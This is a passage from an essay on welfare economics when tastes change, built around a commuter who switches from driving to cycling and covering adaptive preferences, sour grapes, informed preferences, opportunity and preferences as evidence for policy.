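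Studies of actual fuel taxes in Sweden and British Columbia also found that drivers responded more strongly to a carbon tax than to an ordinary fuel price change of the same size. Mattauch and colleagues consider this compatible with crowding in. But drivers may respond more strongly because they expect a tax to last longer than a rise in the price of oil. The example of the person who looks ahead shows that people can respond twice as strongly to a lasting price rise as to a temporary one, even if both affect their tastes in the same way.

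None of this evidence shows that a carbon tax changes tastes permanently. The experiments measured choices people made while looking at the tax, whereas Bowles would count a preference as changed only if people still acted on it when the tax no longer applied. Mattauch and colleagues call some of their assumptions "heroic", including the idea that one number can stand for values, habits and tastes together. Their model shows convincingly that a government could set the wrong tax by ignoring changes in taste, but not whether the right tax is higher or lower. Until there is better evidence, a government would be unwise to cut its carbon tax by 38 per cent in the hope that changes in taste will make up the difference.

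There is also the political objection that a government allowed to choose policies for their effect on tastes may start to decide what people ought to want. Konc, Mattauch and Stern (2022), in *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous*, reply that if societies don't openly discuss how preferences form, special interests may shape them instead. This is a good reason to study how a tram line would affect tastes before building it, but it doesn't settle whether the new tastes would be better than the old ones.

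### When fixed tastes are good enough

Hargreaves Heap (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change?*, calls preference change a "blind spot" for economics. The paper argues that economists have largely ignored it, although it makes explaining behaviour and recommending policies seriously difficult, and that they need help from philosophy and politics. This criticism is too strong for research on demand, where economists have published hundreds of estimates of habits alone. It seems fairer for policy advice, since Mattauch and colleagues note that economists assessing a tax or a large construction project normally leave out any changes in preferences that it causes.

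Leaving changes in taste out of a prediction is often sensible. A supermarket that wants to know how much more milk it will sell next month if it cuts the price by 2 per cent can safely assume that its customers' tastes won't change. They have drunk milk for years, the price cut is small, and a month gives them little time to acquire a new habit. Even if their tastes change slightly, estimating the change from a few weeks of sales would probably make the forecast worse.

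The assumption becomes less safe as the period grows longer, the change larger or the product less familiar. The first people to buy electric cars, for example, may be a poor guide to what others will want after ten years of riding in their neighbours' cars. A small change can also have large effects if a society is close to a threshold, as the 10 per cent tax did in the example. A transport ministry planning a metro line to last sixty years can't learn much from today's drivers about how people who grow up beside its stations will want to travel.

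## How to judge welfare when tastes change

Suppose a commuter has driven to work for years. Driving and cycling cost her the same, but she would pay up to 10 a week to be able to drive and only up to 6 to be able to cycle. The city then closes her route to cars, and she takes up cycling. A year later, she would pay up to 7 a week to be able to drive and up to 9 to be able to cycle.

| Tastes | Car | Bicycle | Effect of switching to the bicycle |
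|---|---|---|---|
| When used to driving | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| When used to cycling | 7 | 9 | +2 |

In the monopoly example, the advertising campaign lowered welfare by 4 under both the old tastes and the new ones. Here, whether the commuter has gained or lost depends on which tastes the economist uses.

### Why the figures don't simply add up

An economist who knows only how she ranks the car and the bicycle can't add −4 and 2 and conclude that she has lost 2. If we triple her figures as a cyclist, to 21 and 27, she still ranks the bicycle first, but her gain becomes 6 and the total becomes +2.

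Measuring both sets of values in money rules out the tripling, but it doesn't show that a unit of money means as much to her when she is a cyclist as it did when she was a driver. Adding the two figures treats her earlier and later selves like two people whose gains in money count equally. Marshall had already warned against assuming that such gains count equally for rich and poor.

She might instead think of the switch as an investment, in which she loses 4 a week until she gets used to cycling and then gains 2 a week for good. But the 2 is the difference between cycling and driving for someone who has come to like cycling. If the city had left the road open, she would still be a driver and get 10 a week from her car. As a cyclist she gets 9, so she seems to have lost 1 a week.

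Even this comparison assumes that cycling hasn't changed how good the rest of her life is. The 10 and the 9 measure only how much better it is for her to travel that way than not to travel at all. If the exercise has put her in a better mood all day, she may be better off even though 9 is less than 10.

### Old tastes, new tastes or both

The case for using her old tastes is that she had them when the city made its decision. If the council had asked her, she would have said no, and she might reasonably resent a policy she approves of only because it changed her. But an economist who always used old tastes would advise a city of drivers to keep its roads and a city of cyclists to keep its cycle lanes, even if the two cities were otherwise identical. Also, many people who will use a metro line over sixty years have not been born when work begins, so they have no old tastes to consult.

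One way to judge a change is by the person's new tastes, since she will have them when she lives with the result. But any policy that gets people to like it looks good by this standard. A government could abolish elections, teach schoolchildren to be glad of it, and then cite their approval as justification.

A more cautious economist might call a change an improvement only if the commuter prefers it by both her old tastes and her new ones. Suppose her employer installs showers that make cycling worth 5 more to her under both. Cycling is then worth 11 to her with a driver's tastes and 14 with a cyclist's, so the switch is better by both. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, by the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli, describes a similar rule proposed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. Under their rule, one option is clearly better than another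 only if a person never chooses the second when the first is available.

Without the showers, this rule leaves the commuter's case undecided, which is different from finding the car and the bicycle equally good. If they were equally good, an extra 1 a week for cycling would make the bicycle better. But even with the extra 1, the switch loses 3 by her old tastes and gains 3 by her new ones, so the case is still undecided. The council still has to do something with the road, and a rule that counts a change as an improvement only if it is better by everyone's tastes will tend to leave things as they are.

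### A ranking of tastes

She may also care which tastes she has. If she would rather be a keen cyclist than a keen driver, there is more reason to judge the switch by her new tastes, and by those she gains 2. Mattauch and colleagues raise this possibility for carbon pricing, because a consumer may like herself better when she cares about the environment.

Her journeys to work can't reveal such a ranking. The economists Robert Pollak and Terence Wales made a similar point about families in 1979. A couple's purchases show how they rank baskets of goods when they have three children, but not whether they are better off than they would have been with two.

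The economist John Harsanyi thought people could make such comparisons by imagining another person's life together with that person's tastes. The commuter would compare driving as someone who likes driving with cycling as someone who likes cycling. Harsanyi also thought that people who knew enough about what causes tastes would largely agree in these comparisons, which is close to Stigler and Becker's view that everyone shares the same deeper ranking. But the commuter's answer may depend on whether she currently drives or cycles. She may dread becoming a keen cyclist while she still drives, then regret her years of driving once she has switched.

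Herbert Gintis argued in the 1970s that economists should consider how schools and workplaces form people, as well as what those people can then buy. Someone still has to judge which people have turned out better. *A Reformulation of Normative Economics for Models with Endogenous Preferences* proposes making that judgment openly, by ranking outcomes for virtue and combining that ranking with an ordinary measure of welfare. A council that admired cyclists could then count the switch as good for the city, but it would have to admit that this is a different claim from saying the switch was good for the commuter.

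### Improvements that don't go round in circles

In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), the German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker asked whether the commuter could get from one life to the other by steps that were each an improvement, rather than comparing the two lives directly. A step is an improvement if, by the tastes she has when she takes it, she prefers her new situation to the one she just left.

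This test would be worthless if a series of improvements could bring her back to where she started. Von Weizsäcker showed that it can't if her preferences are *adaptive*, which means that getting used to something makes people value it more compared with the alternatives. (Adaptive utility is a different idea.)

The commuter's preferences are adaptive. If the city leaves the road open and pays her to cycle, it has to offer more than 4 a week. Once she is used to cycling, she will go back to driving only for a payment at least 2 a week higher than the one for cycling. She can therefore return to driving by steps she approves of, but she ends up with over 6 a week more than when she began.

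Suppose a man tires of whatever he is used to. When he drives to work, the car is worth 7 a week to him and the bicycle 9, but once he cycles, the car is worth 10 and the bicycle 6. Each switch permanently costs him 1 a week. By his tastes at the time, he gains 1 when he switches to the bicycle and 3 when he switches back to the car. He is now driving again with 2 a week less than before, although he approved of both steps. After ten such rounds he is 20 a week poorer. If he simply enjoys change, an economist could count variety as one of the things he is buying, and he may think it worth the money. But his approval of each step is no evidence that his life is getting better.

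Von Weizsäcker proved a version of this result for two goods in 1971 and later extended it to any number. *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014) states the strongest form. When past consumption shapes preferences, those preferences are adaptive if, and only if, a series of improvements never leads back to where it started. If they are adaptive, then under some technical conditions there is a fixed scale, $V$, that ranks one situation above another exactly when a person can reach the first from the second through a series of improvements. Economists could rank situations by $V$ even though people's tastes change.

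The theory assumes that people can change their consumption in small steps. Let $s$ be the share of trips that the commuter cycles and $m$ any extra weekly income, and suppose her tastes shift evenly as $s$ rises. At any point, a complete switch from car to bicycle is worth $-4+6s$ to her, which runs from −4 when she always drives to 2 when she always cycles. Adding up the small steps gives

$$V=m-4s+3s^2.$$

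With no extra income, $V$ is 0 if she always drives and −1 if she always cycles, so by this measure the switch leaves her worse off by 1 a week. If the city moved slowly, it could get her to cycle all the time for an eventual payment of a little over 1 a week. It would first have to raise the payment to about 1.33 by the time she cycled two thirds of her trips. From then on she would prefer to cycle more without any further increase, and the city could cut the payment by about 0.33 without making any step a loss to her.

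If she already cycles every day and nobody pays her to change, she will keep cycling even though $V$ is higher for driving, because each of her first small steps back towards driving would be a loss. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, recognises that people can settle like this for an option that is better than any similar one but not the best they could reach.

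It is less clear that $V$ measures how well off she is. Pollak argued in 1976 that a utility function may describe people's demand in the long run, after their habits have adjusted, and still have no significance for welfare. Smoking, for example, makes a smoker value cigarettes more, so his preferences are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense. If he increases his daily count by one each month, and each month prefers the new number to the old, he is on a path of improvement up to forty a day.

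Von Weizsäcker relies here on what he calls the Improvement Axiom, the assumption that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even when they know their preferences will change along the way. That seems reasonable for someone whose income is rising, but a teenager who could foresee smoking forty cigarettes a day might well prefer to stay where she was.

Von Weizsäcker also calls the success of Western societies over several centuries "proof" that preferences are adaptive. This is hard to accept, since those societies could have grown richer in the same way if everyone's tastes had stayed fixed.

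### Sour grapes

In 1982 the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences as a reason not to trust people's satisfaction as a measure of their welfare. His example was the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare depends only on satisfying preferences, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes.

Suppose instead that the commuter's road stays open, but she loses her job, takes a worse one and starts cycling because she can no longer afford to run a car. After a year, driving is worth 7 to her and cycling 9, as before. An economist who used her new tastes would report that losing the car had made her better off by 2 a week.

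Elster objected to only some of the changes in taste that follow a change in circumstances. He distinguished the fox's unconscious adjustment from deliberately learning to enjoy what one can have, and from finding out through experience that one likes something. He suggested that learned preferences tend to last, whereas a preference that comes from resignation is likely to disappear once the obstacle does. So the commuter has probably found something she likes if she keeps cycling after a better job lets her afford a car, but sour grapes are the likelier explanation if she goes straight back to driving.

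Amartya Sen was concerned with people who have been poor or dominated for so long that they have learned to expect little and take pleasure in small things. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. The widows were very unlikely to have been so much healthier. They had probably come to regard poor health as normal, or as something they had no right to complain about.

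Asking people how satisfied they are, as Kahneman and Sugden considered doing, doesn't avoid this problem. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) points out that institutions can shape the aspirations people judge their lives against. Someone can then report high satisfaction because she has stopped hoping for more.

The obvious worry about this argument is paternalism. If an official may dismiss the widows' contentment as adaptation, he may do the same to monks, to people with disabilities who say their lives are good, or to anyone else whose life he would not want. A similar danger arises when people's choices are inconsistent. A blog article from LSE gives the example of someone who sometimes takes skimmed milk in coffee and sometimes full-fat. It is often unclear which choice reflects what the person truly wants, and an economist who assumes it is the healthier one is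 probably imposing his own view.

The objection is a reason not to override people, but it doesn't show that contented people are well off. A government can send a doctor to the widows and let them decide whether to see her, or offer the commuter a cheap loan for a car. People who have adapted may turn down such offers at first, so a single refusal shows little. What they do after they have had the option for a while is better evidence than what they said before they had it.

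### What she would want if she knew more

Some philosophers and economists would correct people's preferences before using them to judge welfare. Harsanyi proposed counting the preferences a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts and were in the best state of mind for choosing, and excluding any that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Fumagalli defends a less demanding standard, in which people need accurate information about their options and reasonably consistent rankings, but needn't know everything. This is more practical, because it is hard to say what the commuter would want if she knew everything, and that version of her might be too different from her to judge her life well.

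The standard works well when a mistake explains why her old and new tastes differ. Perhaps as a driver she thought cycling to work would take an hour, when in fact it takes 25 minutes. Her informed preference may then have been for the bicycle all along.

Mistakes might also explain why opinion changed in Ljubljana, which decided in 2007 to close its centre to cars. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) reports that many people opposed the plan but that approval was high once it was in place. People may have feared that the shops would close and then seen that they stayed open. But they may simply have preferred whatever arrangement they were used to, or come to enjoy walking and care less about getting everywhere quickly.

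If the commuter knew all about the time, the weather and the risk of an accident, and cycling was still worth only 6 to her, we can't use informed preferences to decide which of her rankings should count. She is well informed both as a driver and as a cyclist, but she ranks driving and cycling differently once she becomes a cyclist.

Telling people what influenced their choice sometimes makes little difference to it. In 2013 Scott Halpern and colleagues asked seriously ill patients to choose between care that aimed at comfort and treatment that aimed to prolong life. Comfort was chosen by 77 per cent of patients when the form already had that box ticked, 66 per cent when neither box was ticked, and 43 per cent when the other box was ticked. The researchers then told the patients that the ticked boxes had been assigned at random and let them choose again. Only 2 of 132 changed their minds.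 Some may have thought both kinds of care acceptable, but telling patients about the boxes did not bring out a preference that the form had obscured.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that economists who try to correct preferences imagine a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that mistakes hide. Fumagalli replies that economists can check whether preferences are informed and consistent without believing in such an agent, and can often give a range where people's valuations still vary. That is a fair answer to the psychological objection, but the commuter's range runs from a loss of 4 to a gain of 2. Because it includes both losses and gains, it won't help the council much.

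### More to choose from

The British economist Robert Sugden thinks it is good for people to have opportunities to satisfy any preferences they might come to have, whether or not those preferences are consistent, so he would stop looking for the commuter's true preferences. By his measure, one set of options offers more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other and something else that a person might want.

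A city that keeps the road and adds a cycle path therefore serves the commuter whatever her tastes. Closing the road takes away an option, even if she never misses it. Opportunity is also a better measure than satisfaction in cases of sour grapes, because a woman who can't afford a car has fewer options than one who can, however content she is with her bicycle.

Often, however, there isn't room for both. If the council turns the road into a cycle path, the commuter loses one option and gains another, so neither the old set of options nor the new one contains the other. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, criticises Sugden's approach for offering no way to judge such cases, which are common in policy. Counting the options doesn't help, since a choice of twelve bicycles that differ only in colour is hardly more valuable than a choice between a bicycle and a bus. It is hard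 to say which differences matter without asking what people prefer, which Sugden wants to avoid. A person's opportunities also depend on other people's choices. If everyone else drives, cycling on the same road may be legal but too dangerous to be much of an opportunity.

Fumagalli also doubts that more options are always better. The commuter might sell her car to avoid the temptation to use it on wet mornings. Sugden's ideal is a responsible person who regards all her past, present and future choices as her own, and such a person sees no value in being able to restrict her later choices. Sugden accepts that people with harmful addictions may have good reason to restrict themselves, but he thinks these cases are exceptional. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, however, participants gave up money to keep limits on their phone use, which suggests that such cases are fairly common.

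### Being able to become someone else

So far, changes in the commuter's tastes have been a problem because nobody is sure how to measure her welfare when they happen. But Frank Knight thought that people want better wants at least as much as they want to satisfy the ones they have. The American economist James Buchanan described people as partly making themselves, by imagining what they might become and then working towards it. Dold and Rizzo (2021), in *Old Chicago against Static Welfare Economics*, draw on both to argue that the only stable thing about people's preferences is an urge to have better ones, without a clear idea of what would be better. On this view, people explore and contradict themselves as an ordinary part of choosing, and economists who insist on consistent preferences leave this out.

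On this view, whether the commuter has a real chance to find out what suits her matters more than whether she ends up with a car or a bicycle. Lending her a bicycle for a month gives her that chance, and she can return the bicycle. Closing her road gives her a new taste without letting her decide whether to try to acquire it, even if she is later glad of the change.

Sen distinguished between having good options and having control over the process of choosing among them. Dold (2023) thinks economists should care about both. He discusses von Weizsäcker's proposal that preferences deserve respect as long as many influences compete to shape them and no one has a monopoly. By this standard, preferences formed in a town whose only newspaper belonged to a car maker would have a weaker claim to respect. Dold adds that competition isn't enough, because people who face too many options may fall back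 on whatever is easiest or most prominent. People also need the ability and time to think about what they want.

This account probably comes closest to how people think about their own lives, but it gives a council little help with a road, because the council can't let everyone experiment with both arrangements for ever. Freedom to experiment also doesn't guarantee a good result. Someone may think carefully about heroin, try it out of curiosity, and lose much of her ability to try anything else.

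### Knowing what moved you

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, point out that consumer sovereignty conflicts with another common assumption, that a single ranking of options describes a person's welfare in every context. If the commuter chooses the car in one context and the bicycle in another, an economist can't respect both choices and keep a single ranking.

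They propose a weaker principle, *consumer autonomy*, under which a choice can count as showing what is good for a person only if she knows about the irrelevant things that influenced it. They give the example of a voter who cares about a politician's programme but is also swayed, without realising it, by how often the politician appears on social media. That vote doesn't reliably show what the voter wants. They think economists should point out the influence rather than guess how the voter would have voted without it.

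Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest that, to choose autonomously, a person should accept an influence on her choice as well as know about it. A man who knows that he smokes because of a craving, and wishes he didn't, is not choosing autonomously. They suggest that a person can find out whether she accepts an influence by looking at the choice from several of the points of view she has had at different times.

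Suppose the commuter cycles partly because her phone's map always shows the bicycle route first. If she learns this and is annoyed, her choice is weak evidence about her welfare. If she cycles because she has got used to it, she probably knows that already and doesn't mind. But when she drove, she also knew she was used to driving and didn't mind. Both choices pass the test of whether she minds the cause, so the council can't use it to judge whether she has gained from the switch.

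The principle also depends on someone deciding which influences are irrelevant. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev say openly that this decision is the theorist's. Few people would dispute that the order of routes on a screen is irrelevant, but many would disagree about whether growing up among cyclists distorts someone's preferences or is a good reason for having them.

### Preferences as evidence

The 2026 article that discusses Ljubljana makes a different proposal for large changes, such as those in climate policy. It starts with a problem in identifying a person's true preference by checking what fits with her other attitudes. If a man orders cake in the canteen but regrets it whenever he trains for a marathon, his other goals suggest that he would be better off with fruit, and moving the cake to another shelf won't change those goals. But closing a city centre to cars might change how much people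 value speed, quiet and being outdoors, so those values would no longer be a fixed standard for checking their view of the cars.

*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* treats preferences as evidence of what is good for people, not as what makes something good for them. When a person's preferences depend on the context, they give a range of values. In an example the article takes from Bernheim, a man has standing-room tickets for a football match. He would sell them for 20 euros when he is thinking about his career and for 30 when he is thinking about the game. He would want 100 if he believed they were for seats, but the economist leaves out that figure because it rests on a mistake. The tickets are therefore worth between 20 and 30 euros to him, and buying them for 10 would be good for him.

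Sometimes the range includes both gains and losses. Suppose an efficient appliance has an even chance of saving its owner 1,500 euros or costing her 1,000. If she minds losses twice as much as she likes gains, it is worth

$$\tfrac12(1500)-\tfrac12(2\times1000)=-250.$$

If she weighs them equally, it is worth +250. She may weigh them the first way when the appliance differs from what everyone has, and equally when the law has made it normal. Her preferences alone can't show whether such a law would be good for her, so the economist looks for other evidence, such as a trial that measures how people with the appliance fare. However strong that evidence is, the range still limits what a government may claim, because any gain or loss it claims for her must be no larger than at least one of her informed preferences would support.

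For the commuter, the range is a loss of 4 to a gain of 2. Suppose studies of health, injuries and stress suggest that people like her gain about 1 a week from taking up cycling. That lies within the range, so the council can count the switch as a gain of 1. If the studies suggested a gain of 5, the council could count no more than 2. Of the standards here, this one is most likely to give the council an answer, and it doesn't require anyone to declare one set of her tastes the real one.

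It does require someone to put a value on better health and fewer injuries that can be compared with what she would pay. Fumagalli objects that nobody can tell when preferences are good evidence of welfare without some theory of what welfare is. Defenders of the evidential view reply that we know, even without a complete theory, that health and enjoyment are usually good for people. That is enough when all the evidence points the same way, but it won't settle a case where cycling makes people healthier and leaves them less time with their children.

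The article calls preferences with a range "fuzzy", which fits the man with the football tickets better than the commuter. She was quite sure she preferred driving and is now quite sure she prefers cycling, so only the economist is unsure which preference to use.

The limits also depend on which situations people have been in, or can imagine well enough to have a preference about. They protect people from officials who think they know best, but they can also block help for people who have adapted to having very little. If the widows near Calcutta would have turned down a doctor in every situation they had known, the limits would have ruled out sending them one.
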